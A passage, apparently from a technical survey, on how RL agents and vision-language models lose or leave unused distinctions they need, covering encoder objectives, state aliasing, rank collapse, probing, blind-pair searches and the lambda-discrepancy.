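The second game, catcher-grip, replaces the paddle with a gripper that has to be open to catch the fruit. One action sets the gripper completely, so its current state doesn't help predict its future state when the action is unknown. The state-only encoder didn't retain the gripper's state, and the decoder guessed whether it was open or closed about as well as chance. An agent using this encoder could do no better than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward encoder retained the information the agent needed in both games, and agents using it did at least as well as agents trained on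 the reward alone.

In theory, an encoder that maximizes the inverse objective may drop the fruit but does not have to, since an encoder that keeps the whole image also maximizes it. Rakelly and colleagues therefore penalized the total information in the inverse encoder's embedding, setting the penalty as high as they could without making the action harder to predict. The inverse encoder lost the fruit partly because of that penalty. The state-only encoder lost the gripper without such a penalty, so that loss is stronger evidence about ordinary training.

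In a further test, ten coloured circles appeared in the background at new random places in every frame. The inverse encoder now failed in both games and the state-only encoder failed in catcher-grip, by wider margins than before. RL directly from the images also did poorly. An encoder whose training objective doesn't require it to represent the fruit can use its capacity on the circles instead. The inverse encoder also failed to represent the fruit when the training data came from an expert player, so random play was not the cause.

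Rakelly and colleagues trained value networks to reproduce the optimal action values from each frozen embedding. The average error was about the same for good and bad encoders, but the policies based on the bad ones performed worse. The researchers suspect that small errors in a few states changed the choice of action. A detector that monitors average value error would have missed a blind spot the researchers already knew about.

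### Inferring the missing feature from behaviour

The decoder in these experiments needs access to the embedding. The Generative Error Model, the 2021 method by Ramakrishnan and colleagues that infers a mask of unobserved features, needs only the actor's behaviour. It describes how an error comes about in four steps:

1. A mask b removes some features from the true state sᵢ and leaves an observation oᵢ.
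2. The actor fills the gaps with an assumption, which gives an imagined state s.
3. With probability 1 − η the actor takes the best action for the imagined state, and with probability η a random one.
4. The observer checks whether that action is acceptable in the true state.

The method then works backwards from a set D of recorded states and actions to the mask and the noise rate:

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) P(η) ∏ᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) π\*(aᵢ | s, η).

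Errors suggest a missing feature if they are repeatedly of one kind, and noise if they are spread over all situations. In a simplified case, an agent can either collect an object or avoid it, it should avoid red ones, and η is 0.1. A colour-blind agent that takes every object for green collects a red one with probability 0.95, and an agent that sees colour does so with probability 0.05. One collected red object therefore favours colour-blindness by 19 to 1, and two favour it by 361 to 1. If η were 0.4, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2, and each mistake would favour colour-blindness by only 4 to 1.

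In the test with the colour-blind agent, the method favoured the right mask but estimated the noise poorly. The agent acted at random 10% of the time, but the method rated 40%, the highest value it could choose, as most likely. Including the noise still helped, because when Ramakrishnan and colleagues raised the true rate to 30% and fixed the assumed rate at 1%, the method attributed random mistakes to an inability to observe features that the agent could in fact observe. The method could also estimate what the agent assumed in place of the missing feature. About 80% of the time, the agent's actions matched those of an agent that took the object to be green.

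The kitchen study was much harder. Participants had two minutes to memorize three recipes and then made 25 dishes, with a short look at the menu after every five. About 24% of their actions were errors, with 7 percentage points from the indistinguishable salt and sugar and 17 from everything else. The method found the exact mask nearly as often as a version given roughly the right noise rate, while a version with the rate fixed at 1% did very badly. The method also correctly inferred that people mistook the container of salt for sugar.

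The method requires a complete list of features, which can be long. The kitchen state has 22 features, which allow about 4 million masks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues considered only masks that hide up to three of the 14 ingredient locations, which leaves 470. Omitting a feature would be worse than having a long list. If colour were missing, no mask could express colour-blindness, and the method would have to attribute the agent's mistakes to noise or to some other feature. A high noise estimate might then suggest an unlisted blind spot, but it would be weak evidence, since the method estimated 40% noise when the true rate was 10%.

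In a simulator, the program's variables could replace a hand-written list of candidate features. Rakelly and colleagues did this when they checked their encoders for the position of the fruit and the state of the gripper. For photographs or text, people or another model would have to propose the features, and the method could find only those they proposed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest masks with values between 0 and 1, for something like a dimly lit area. They also suggest a version of the model in which the actor responds directly to its flawed observation without imagining the rest. These changes make the mask more flexible, but an observer would still need to describe the true state.

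### Merging caused by policy-gradient training

In the studies above, the experimenters chose an encoder objective or withheld information from the actor. An agent can also lose a distinction when it trains on the reward alone and its input contains everything it needs. El Asri and Trischler (2019), in *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, looked for this loss in recurrent networks, which carry an embedding from one step to the next. They compared REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that raises the probability of actions followed by high returns, with DQN, which learns action values.

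El Asri and Trischler's maze has three states. From the start, going right gives a reward of −0.5 and leads to state x₁, while going left gives −0.7 and leads to x₂. Right is the best action in both x₁ and x₂, but its reward is 0.7 in x₁ and 1 in x₂. The best plan is therefore to go left and then right, for a total reward of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for going right twice. They suspected that REINFORCE would merge x₁ and x₂ because it should learn the same action probabilities for both, while DQN has to distinguish them to predict their different values. The table gives the number of runs out of 50 that missed the best plan, for two common types of recurrent network.

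| Training method | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 14 | 10 |
| REINFORCE with a bonus for varied actions | 6 | 1 |
| DQN with random exploration | 5 | 2 |

These counts alone do not show that DQN is safer. DQN explored at random, and once REINFORCE had an exploration bonus too, the two methods failed about equally often. (The paper's text gives slightly lower failure rates for DQN than its table does.)

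Better evidence comes from the embeddings and from a change to the maze. In a failed REINFORCE run, the distance between the embeddings of x₁ and x₂ quickly fell to zero. DQN's embeddings had not merged, so El Asri and Trischler attribute its failures to too little exploration. When they swapped the rewards in x₁ so that the two states no longer had the same best action, the LSTM never failed and the GRU failed four times. But the distance alone is an unreliable warning sign, because it also fell to nearly zero in a successful run, after the agent had learned the best plan and stopped visiting x₁.

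The problem became much more common when each action was a sequence of two words. 46 of 50 runs failed when the best sequences were the same in both states, compared with 5 when they differed. The problem also appeared in a text adventure where the player has to go west twice, at different points in the story. As the embeddings of the two situations moved closer together, the agent became more likely to go east at the final step, which is correct after the first trip west but not after the second. Simple networks without recurrence never failed in the maze, so El Asri and Trischler concluded that the problem was specific to recurrent networks.

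More recent evidence suggests that the tendency is more widespread. In *Imitate Optimal Policy*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that under policy-gradient training in a 12-state grid, the last-layer embeddings of states with the same best action converged to a single point. They found the same pattern in a car-racing game, but not in Breakout or Pong, where the agent explores only part of the game and needs some actions far more often than others. They consider the convergence desirable because it leaves the largest possible angles between the actions. Their method fixes the final layer to encourage this convergence, and they report faster and more stable learning.

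This may well be an improvement for the training task. But an embedding that depends only on the best action retains nothing else about the state, so full convergence in a simulator without ambulances would erase the differences between vehicles that matter on a real road.

### Loss of feature rank

Training can also compress the embeddings of all states at once. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues measured this in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) using the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. They put the embeddings of many states in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure the spread in each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99% of the total. For example, if the singular values are 70, 25, 4.5 and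 0.5, the largest two add up to 95% of the total and the largest three to 99.5%, so the effective rank is 3.

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that learned action values for Atari games from a fixed set of recorded play. The rank of the embedding settled and then fell until only 20 to 100 of its 512 directions were active. They traced the fall to bootstrapping, in which a network trains towards targets computed from its own earlier estimates. When they used observed returns as targets instead, the rank did not collapse. In a small grid where they could calculate the true optimal values, a linear readout of the embedding predicted those values less accurately as the rank fell.

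A penalty on unequal singular values improved the scores of one method trained offline in all 16 Atari games tested, by a median of 74.5%. When the same method was trained online, the penalty lowered the median score by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues say that the penalty treats a symptom.

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, found a similar decline in PPO, a popular policy-gradient method. The rank of the policy network fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight combinations of simulated robot and activation function. In the worst runs, almost every unit in the last hidden layer stopped responding. The action probabilities then depended only on a constant, so they were the same in every state, which is the most extreme blind spot possible. The usual check for a stuck policy would miss this, because the policy chose almost at random everywhere and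 its actions still looked varied. Measuring how much the action probabilities differed between states revealed the collapse.

PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, but this limit also failed. Once the embeddings of two states point in the same direction, an update for one state changes the action probabilities in the other by more than the limit allows. Moalla and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer. With this penalty, they no longer saw performance collapse in two of the Atari games where it had occurred.

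An embedding's rank can fall without any states being merged, so rank does not measure merging. An embedding of rank 1 can still give every state its own position along a line. However, a linear policy head choosing between two actions could not take one action at both ends of the line and the other in the middle, so some distinctions would go unused. An embedding can also have a high rank and still omit the one feature that matters, as an encoder might if it recorded ten coloured circles and no fruit. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say where useful compression ends and harmful aliasing begins. In their Atari games, problems started at single-digit ranks.

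Follow-up work supports this caution. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained web agents with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a moderately high learning rate cut the success rate from 49% to 33% and greatly reduced the rank of the late layers. A higher rate cut success to zero, but the rank stayed at or above its starting level. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the mismatch between rank and ability was more general.

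*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reports that representations collapsed without runaway value estimates in one simulated robot task, while another task showed a warning of runaway values without collapse. The representations' rank was highest before any training in 204 of the 234 runs, so some of the decline in rank may be ordinary learning.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) finds that language models' feature vectors often point in similar directions, and argues that part of each update therefore only increases the model's confidence in whatever it has sampled. Researchers still use rank as a diagnostic; *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), for example, combines rank with a measure of how much the agent's actions vary between states. This combination would detect the total collapse that Moalla and colleagues describe, but could easily miss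 a single pair of merged states.

No one yet knows how often an ordinary agent loses a distinction it needs. In the experiments where the lost feature is known, researchers chose games, masks or rewards to produce the loss, so we can infer little about other agents from the failure rates. Catcher-grip's designers, for example, built it because they expected from theory that the state-only encoder would ignore the gripper. Rank also declined in standard games, where nobody had planned it, but the "five of six games" figure counts games in which embeddings were compressed. Nobody established which situations had become indistinguishable or whether they called for different actions. To estimate how common such losses are, researchers would need to check specific distinctions in encoders that nobody had set up to fail.

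## Measuring what trained encoders keep and lose

Researchers have two ways to check an encoder that wasn't deliberately built to fail. If they can list the distinctions that might matter, they can train a probe for each one and see which ones can be recovered from the embedding. Without a list, they can search a large collection of inputs for pairs that the encoder places close together, then ask people what differs within each pair. This search can find distinctions that nobody thought to probe for, but it requires an independent measure of how different two inputs really are.

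### Training and checking a probe

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a driving agent's embedding records the presence of an ambulance. The developer runs images labelled for ambulances through the encoder, then trains a small classifier, called a probe and often linear, to predict the label from the embedding. The encoder's weights stay fixed during this step. Otherwise the encoder might learn to represent ambulances because of the probe's training, and the score would describe a different encoder. The developer scores the probe on images it did not train on, which should come from different drives. Consecutive frames from one camera are nearly identical, so a probe could do well on them by memorizing.

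A probe's raw score means little without a baseline. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, a probe that always answers "no ambulance" is right 99.9% of the time. Shuffling the labels gives a more general baseline. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which probes 14 frozen image encoders, retrains each probe 1,000 times on shuffled labels and compares its real score with the 95th percentile of the scores from shuffled labels. A third baseline is an encoder with random weights, which shows how much information the architecture preserves without training. A network trained to predict the labels directly from the pixels gives a rough upper limit.

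Even a score near the shuffled baseline doesn't prove that the information is absent. The probes in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* read an average of the encoder's features, and averaging over a whole image can easily obscure a small object. The paper concludes only that these probes recovered little.

A probe can also score well on a distinction that a trained agent doesn't use. Probes often score well even on encoders with random weights, whose embeddings no policy has ever used. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity inside the network and watch the output. In activation patching, for example, they run the network on one input, replace some of its internal vectors with vectors from another input, and check whether the output changes.

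Probing models that take both text and images requires one more control, which is to test them with the image removed. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a warning by Liao and colleagues that, without this control, probes can overstate how much a model relies on the image. If a question is about the colour of a banana, for example, a probe may read "yellow" from the words alone.

### Game variables in 22 Atari games

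Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, took their list of distinctions from the games' own variables. An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of memory, where the program stores variables such as the position of the ball or the room the player is in. Anand and colleagues used published, annotated versions of the program code to work out which byte held which variable. This let them automatically label 308 variables in 22 games.

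They trained a linear probe for each variable on 35,000 frames and tested it on another 10,000. Each probe chose among 256 answers, one for each value a byte can take, so a position off by one pixel counted as wrong. They removed duplicates between the training and test frames and left out variables that hardly varied.

The table gives the average F1 for each type of variable on frames from random play. The variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and reconstruct each frame. ST-DIM, the method Anand and colleagues propose, learns to recognize which patches come from consecutive frames. The supervised network trains on the labels.

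| Type of variable | Untrained network | VAE | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives, displays | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

All four encoders scored lowest on small objects, such as balls and missiles. The VAE did no better on them than an untrained network, and always guessing the most common value would have scored 0.14. Anand and colleagues suggest that when a network is trained to reproduce pixels, leaving out an object made of only a few pixels, such as the ball in Pong, adds very little error. The supervised network also scored lowest on small objects, so the low scores aren't entirely due to the encoders.

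An encoder can keep the wrong information, as happened in the game Boxing. CPC, which learns to match each embedding with the one that follows it some steps later, gave an F1 of 0.79 for the clock but only 0.15 and 0.04 for the opponent's horizontal and vertical position. The clock is enough to tell one moment of the match from another, so training put little pressure on the encoder to represent the boxers too. A network that predicts the next frame's pixels did worse on the clock, at 0.27, and better on the opponent's position, at 0.49 and 0.42. An average score doesn't show whether the encoder kept the variables that determine the right action, so a search for blind spots should examine the score for each variable.

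All these encoders learned without a reward. Anand and colleagues also made a first attempt to probe agents trained with PPO on the game's reward for 50 million steps. The agents' embeddings scored 0.27 on average, below the 0.38 of an untrained network on the same frames. But a low score doesn't show that an agent was nearly blind. In Pong, the probes scored just 0.09 for an agent that won its games 21 to 0, so it must have responded to the ball.

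One likely explanation is that the probes tested for more detail than the agents needed. The policy head was a single linear layer, so the embedding had to encode the choice between up and down in a form that a linear layer could read, but it didn't have to encode the exact coordinates of the ball and paddle that way. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that policy-gradient training tends to draw together the embeddings of states with the same best action. A probe for whether the ball is above the paddle might well have succeeded where the probes for exact positions failed.

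The result in Montezuma's Revenge is more worrying. A linear probe scored 0.68 on the untrained network and 0.07 on the trained agent, about the same as always guessing the most common value. Training had made the information unreadable to the probe, and the agent earned no points, which gives no reason to think it was using that information in some other form. A collapse like the one Moalla and colleagues observed in PPO would produce this pattern, but Anand and colleagues did not measure rank, and they describe their results on trained agents as preliminary.

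### Searching for blind pairs

Unlike a game's memory, a photograph doesn't come with a list of variables. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced a way to search for what an encoder loses without such a list. It examined CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Vision-language models (VLMs) connect an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model through a small adapter so that the language model can answer questions about pictures. Captions rarely mention details such as which way a dog is facing, so CLIP's embeddings could plausibly capture little about them.

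The search uses a second encoder, DINOv2, as a reference. DINOv2 learned from images alone, without captions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute a CLIP embedding and a DINOv2 embedding for each image in two large public collections.
2. Measure how similar two images are under each encoder by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.
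3. Keep the pairs whose similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.
4. Have people look at each pair, name the visual difference and write a simple question about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?"
5. Put the question to a VLM once for each image, and give it credit only if both answers are right.

The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 300 questions about 150 pairs. Guessing gets both answers right for 25% of pairs. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, got both right for 38.7%, and the open model LLaVA-1.5 did so for 24.7%. People answered 95.7% of individual questions correctly, which would correspond to about 92% of pairs if their errors were independent. Swapping the order of the answer options hardly changed GPT-4V's score.

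These scores are from late 2023, and developers have since released several generations of models, so the scores don't show whether a VLM in 2026 can tell left from right. Anyone can repeat the search on a newer encoder.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to find patterns in the questions, and it found nine, including direction, counting, viewpoint and the presence of a specific feature. When they tested larger CLIP-style models on 15 pairs per pattern, more parameters and data helped with only two patterns, colour and the state of an object. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, did badly on the same patterns as CLIP, and the correlation between their scores across patterns was 0.87.

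That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is calculated from nine points and some patterns may be hard for any system. Google's Bard, whose encoder was not public, had a correlation of 0.79, higher than the 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which is known to use CLIP.

A high cosine similarity also doesn't mean the difference is gone. Cosine similarity avoids the scale problem of plain distances, but two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular ones. A probe may detect a difference of that size. The search also compares only one vector per image, while LLaVA's language model receives 256 or 576, depending on resolution. Two images could have almost identical summary vectors and still differ clearly in the vectors for the patch that shows the dog's head.

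In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found evidence that VLMs often do retain such details. They selected image pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99, wrote yes/no questions about the visible differences, and kept 101 images on which GPT-4V had failed. They then asked models to describe the same detail in their own words. GPT-4o answered 60% of the yes/no questions correctly but described the detail correctly for 84% of the images. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 35% and 49%.

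The right answer to every yes/no question in this test was "no", so a model that tends to say "yes" would show the same gap. Zhao and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 ordinary yes/no questions whose images weren't selected for difficulty, though a bias towards one answer could still affect the results. The model failed 192 questions, but in 79 of those cases it could describe the relevant detail correctly. In those cases the encoder had kept enough information for a correct description, and the language model had failed to use it for the short answer. A blind pair is therefore a good place to look for a blind spot, but it doesn't establish that the encoder lost anything.

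### What the reference encoder misses

The search misses any distinction that both encoders lose. If CLIP and DINOv2 both place a van and an ambulance close together, the pair fails the second threshold and the search excludes it. The number of pairs found is therefore not an estimate of how many blind spots an encoder has. An encoder could even appear to improve if the researchers switched to a reference encoder with similar weaknesses.

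Using several reference encoders would catch more distinctions, because only one of them would need to separate a pair. This helps less if the encoders were trained on similar images or by similar methods. Zhao and colleagues used no reference encoder and had people look through pairs with very similar CLIP embeddings. People can notice differences that every available encoder misses, but most pairs with similar CLIP embeddings probably show similar things, and a collection of a million images contains about 500 billion pairs.

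The reference can also cause false alarms, because DINOv2 may give very different embeddings to two photographs that differ only in ways nobody cares about. In the fourth step, people therefore judge whether a difference matters, just as the overseer judges whether an action is acceptable.

### Finding blind pairs in text

The image search adapted an earlier method for text. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, built a system called MultiMon to test the text encoders of image generators. If an image generator gets nearly the same embedding for "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", it will tend to produce the same picture for both, and that picture will be wrong for at least one of them. Tong and colleagues call this erroneous agreement. They can find these failures by comparing embeddings, without generating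 images, which would be slow.

MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a collection. It discards pairs whose similarity is 0.7 or higher in DistilRoBERTa, a language encoder that serves as the reference, and keeps the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. A language model then describes the general kinds of error in these pairs, such as "ignores negation". The language model also writes new pairs of sentences for each description, and MultiMon checks whether CLIP gives them similar embeddings too. This tests whether the description is correct, because a vague or mistaken one would produce few new failures.

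With GPT-4 as the language model, MultiMon found 14 kinds of failure in CLIP's text encoder, including negation, quantity and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs passed the similarity threshold. GPT-4's training data might have described CLIP's weaknesses, so Tong and colleagues also asked it to list them without showing it any pairs, and its list included only two of the 14.

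Tong and colleagues also checked that similar embeddings led to wrong pictures. Two of them labelled images for 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a version that started from random pairs, without knowing which were which. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and about 20% of the others. When they restricted the search to sentences about driving, they found that CLIP might not distinguish a pedestrian crossing the street from a cyclist crossing it.

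They repeated the whole search on another text encoder, T5, and found eight kinds of failure, two of which did not occur in CLIP. Most of the CLIP failures they tried also caused errors in image generators with other encoders. This helps someone who cannot inspect a system's encoder, but it also suggests that separately trained encoders share many weaknesses, which makes it harder to choose a reference.

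### Adapting the search to an agent

Tong and colleagues treat similar embeddings of different captions as a sign of trouble, because different captions usually call for different pictures. They argue that their method could in principle find failures in any system, but the reasoning about captions doesn't carry over directly to agents, because the right action is often the same for different observations. For example, an agent that treats a red car and a blue car alike has made no mistake.

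To search for an agent's blind spots, the developer would therefore need to find pairs of observations with similar embeddings, then ask the overseer which actions are acceptable for each observation and keep only the pairs with no acceptable action in common. Checking only pairs can miss a blind spot, so the developer would also have to check larger groups of neighbouring embeddings.

The embeddings should come from the layer that feeds the policy head and include the contents of the agent's memory, if it has one. Neighbouring frames from the same run are nearly identical and usually require the same action, so pairs of them would dominate the results if they were included. The developer could exclude them by requiring the two observations in each pair to come from different runs.

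In a simulator, the true state can replace the reference encoder. The program's variables record every difference that the simulator represents, so the search would not miss a distinction because the reference encoder had lost it too. But a simulator without ambulances cannot supply a pair that contains one. Such pairs would have to come from real recordings or edited images, where the search again depends on people or another encoder to detect what has changed.

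This procedure would also need fewer labels than the random sampling that worked well in Catcher. The overseer would judge only pairs that the agent is likely to confuse, and labels are most informative for those pairs. How many real blind spots it would find depends on how closely small distances in the embedding correspond to identical actions. The van and ambulance example shows that this correspondence can be weak.

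### Small objects in world models

A world model can also discard details before they reach an agent's own encoder. A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen in an environment after each action. An agent can train on these predictions, which requires far less experience in the real environment. Many world models first compress each frame into a short sequence of discrete codes, so the agent learns only about the details that the codes keep.

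In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of world model on Atari games. IRIS, an earlier system, turns each frame into discrete codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer. DIAMOND, their own system, predicts the next frame directly as an image by starting from noise and removing it in three steps. To compare the images the two systems generate, they trained both on the same 100,000 frames of expert play.

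The frames from IRIS had errors that affected only a few pixels but were important. In Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and then into a reward again over consecutive frames. An agent cannot learn to avoid enemies and collect rewards if one keeps turning into the other. In Breakout, the bricks and the score were inconsistent, and in Road Runner, the small dots that the player collects changed from frame to frame. Alonso and colleagues found none of these errors in DIAMOND's frames.

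Agents trained in the two world models also scored differently after about two hours of play each. The table includes the three games that Alonso and colleagues single out for their small details and two games where IRIS did better.

| Game | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 3,699 |
| Breakout | 84 | 133 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 20,673 |
| Battle Zone | 13,074 | 4,702 |
| Demon Attack | 2,034 | 288 |

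DIAMOND's agent scored higher in 18 of the 26 games. Alonso and colleagues attribute the improvement to the world model because the two agents are otherwise similar. That explanation is reasonable for the first three games, where the visible errors involve exactly the objects that add or subtract points, but it doesn't explain why the agent trained on better images scored far lower in Demon Attack. The two systems differ in more than compression, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much the lost details lowered performance.

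The comparison also leaves open which part of IRIS causes the errors. The codes may not distinguish an enemy from a reward, or the transformer may predict the wrong codes. Encoding a real frame and decoding it with no prediction in between would separate the two explanations. If the enemy already changes in the decoded frame, the compression causes the error, and a better predictor wouldn't help. More codes per frame would preserve more detail but require more computation.

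An unreliable world model can keep an agent from learning to tell enemies and rewards apart. The real game shows both clearly, and the agent's encoder may be able to separate them, but the training frames give it no consistent reason to do so. A developer who probed only the finished agent might find the distinction missing without discovering that the world model was the cause.

### Information that VLMs encode but do not use

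Recent studies of VLMs more often locate the problem after the image encoder. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs' answers with a direct readout of their image encoders. In one of the six tasks, visual correspondence, the model gets two pictures, with one point marked in the first and four in the second, and has to say which of the four matches the point in the first. The VLM answers in words, while the readout works from the encoder's representations. The VLMs did much worse than their encoders and often performed close to chance.

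Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. They first checked whether the visual information degrades as it passes through the language model, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder. To test whether the wording of the question was at fault, they then trained up to ten extra vectors to put in front of the prompt, which helped only a little. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter and the language model separately, and fine-tuning the language model helped most. They concluded that the language model fails to use information it already receives.

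The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence than the probe results, because the language model is usually much larger than the other two components and has more capacity to learn a new task. But together the results are convincing, because neither the direct readout nor the probes could have recovered information that the encoder had lost.

This seems to contradict *Eyes Wide Shut?*, which attributed failures to the encoder, but the two studies chose their tasks differently. The MMVP questions concern pairs of images that CLIP places close together, while Fu and colleagues used tasks that the encoders can do well. Each choice favours one explanation, so neither study shows how often the encoder is at fault in general.

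*Eyes Wide Shut?* also tests LLaVA with DINOv2 features interleaved with those from CLIP. This raised LLaVA's score on MMVP from 5.5% to 16.7%, but LLaVA-1.5's only from 24.7% to 28.0%. Since the extra features helped, some useful information was probably missing from CLIP's features or hard to extract from them. Yet LLaVA-1.5 stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, even though DINOv2 gives the two images in each pair very different embeddings. The language model may not have learned to use that difference.

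Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) give a more direct estimate in *Encoded but Unused*. They used probes to check whether a model had encoded the evidence needed to correctly answer questions about an object's attributes, such as its colour, material or shape. They estimate that a LLaVA model had encoded this evidence in 84.4% of the cases it got wrong, and a Qwen model in 70.0%.

Such estimates need a correction because probes make mistakes. Suppose a probe chooses among four colours and gives the right one for 80% of a model's errors, but some of these successes may be luck. If the probe always succeeds when the evidence is present and guesses otherwise, the share p of errors where the evidence is present satisfies p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.8, so p is about 73%. A probe that sometimes misses evidence would instead make the estimate too low. Veikherman and colleagues derive bounds that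 allow for imperfect probes, and their conservative lower limits are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Most errors in their tests were therefore failures to use encoded information. The tests covered familiar attributes of visible objects, which encoders are likely to represent well, so the share could be lower for unusual distinctions.

To explain the gap, *VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that VLMs translate an image's contents into words and then compare the words, so their answers tend to miss visual differences that have no name. The models did much better on things with names than on things without, although probes found enough information for both. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. If this explanation is right, a VLM may fail to distinguish two situations because people have no common word for the difference, even if the encoder represents it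 clearly.

The information can also become harder to read at particular layers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested how well the vectors for an image support segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object. Performance rose gradually over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply. Fu and colleagues found no comparable loss, but they tested different tasks. A developer should therefore probe several layers before concluding that a distinction is lost.

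Two further studies changed how the language model handles an image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) masked parts of the input to highlight the image regions that the model's deeper layers attend to. This improved accuracy in four families of VLMs without any training, so the relevant information must already have been present. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala et al., 2025) blocked some of the processing that normally enriches the image vectors, and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss. A language model can evidently compensate for a weak visual representation on some tasks and fail to use a good one on others, so a probe's score on the encoder, whether high or low, predicts the final answer poorly.

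None of these VLM studies measured actions. Every benchmark question concerns a difference that matters for the answer, whereas an agent can safely ignore most of what its encoder records. The studies found that evidence often goes unused, but in an agent this would create a blind spot only where the unused difference changes which actions are acceptable.

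## Signals collected while the agent runs

Probes and searches for blind pairs work on stored inputs. A running agent also produces rewards, an embedding at each step, and any judgments an overseer makes of its actions. Researchers have turned each of these into a warning signal. Comparing two estimates of future reward requires no labels, a novelty detector needs a record of normal operation, and a failure predictor needs someone to mark which episodes or actions went wrong.

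### Two estimates of the same value

An RL agent can estimate the value of a situation in two ways. A full-return estimate waits for each episode to end and averages the returns that followed the situation. A one-step estimate doesn't wait. It adds the next reward to the current estimate for the next observation, so for an observation o followed by reward r and observation o′,

V(o) = average of r + γV(o′).

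The one-step method assumes that o′ contains everything from the past that matters for the future. When this Markov assumption holds, the two estimates agree in the long run. If o′ merges states that lead to different rewards, V(o′) is an average over them, and the one-step method passes that average back to earlier observations.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses the gap between the estimates to detect such mergers. Its main example is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts on a blue or a red square with equal probability and walks down a corridor to a junction, where it turns up or down. The reward is at the upper exit after a blue start and at the lower exit after a red start. The agent has no memory and observes only the colour of the square it is on. The junction looks the same after both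 starts, so neither turn is always right.

If the correct exit gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, later rewards count in full (γ = 1), and the agent always turns upward at the junction, then the full-return estimates are 1 for blue starts and 0 for red starts, because every episode from those starts ends with that reward. The one-step method values the junction at 0.5, because half the visits there end with a reward of 1 and half with 0. It estimates each earlier square only from the next reward and the next square's value, so the corridor and both starting squares also get 0.5.

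If the agent instead goes up with probability p, the full returns are p for blue and 1 − p for red. The junction's value is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for any p, so the gap at each starting square is |p − ½|, which is zero when p = ½.

| Choice at the junction | Full return, blue and red | One-step, blue and red | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up two times in three | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.17 |
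| Coin flip | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

The gap appears at the starting squares, where the agent can still see the colour. At the junction, both methods give 0.5, so a developer who used the largest gap to locate the merged states would look in the wrong place.

The general measure, the λ-discrepancy, uses a parameter λ that sets how far an estimate relies on long returns, from 0 for one-step estimates to 1 for full returns. It is the size of the difference between the action values that two settings of λ produce,

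Λ = ‖Q(λ₁) − Q(λ₂)‖.

In practice this can be the square root of the average squared difference over the observations and actions that the agent meets.

Allen and colleagues prove that if at least one policy produces a nonzero gap in an environment, then all policies do, except for a set of measure zero. As in the proof about language models' embeddings, this follows because the gap is an analytic function, here of the policy. The coin flip is one of the exceptions. An agent that went up 51% of the time would reveal the merger, but its gap would be only 0.01, which sampling noise could easily hide.

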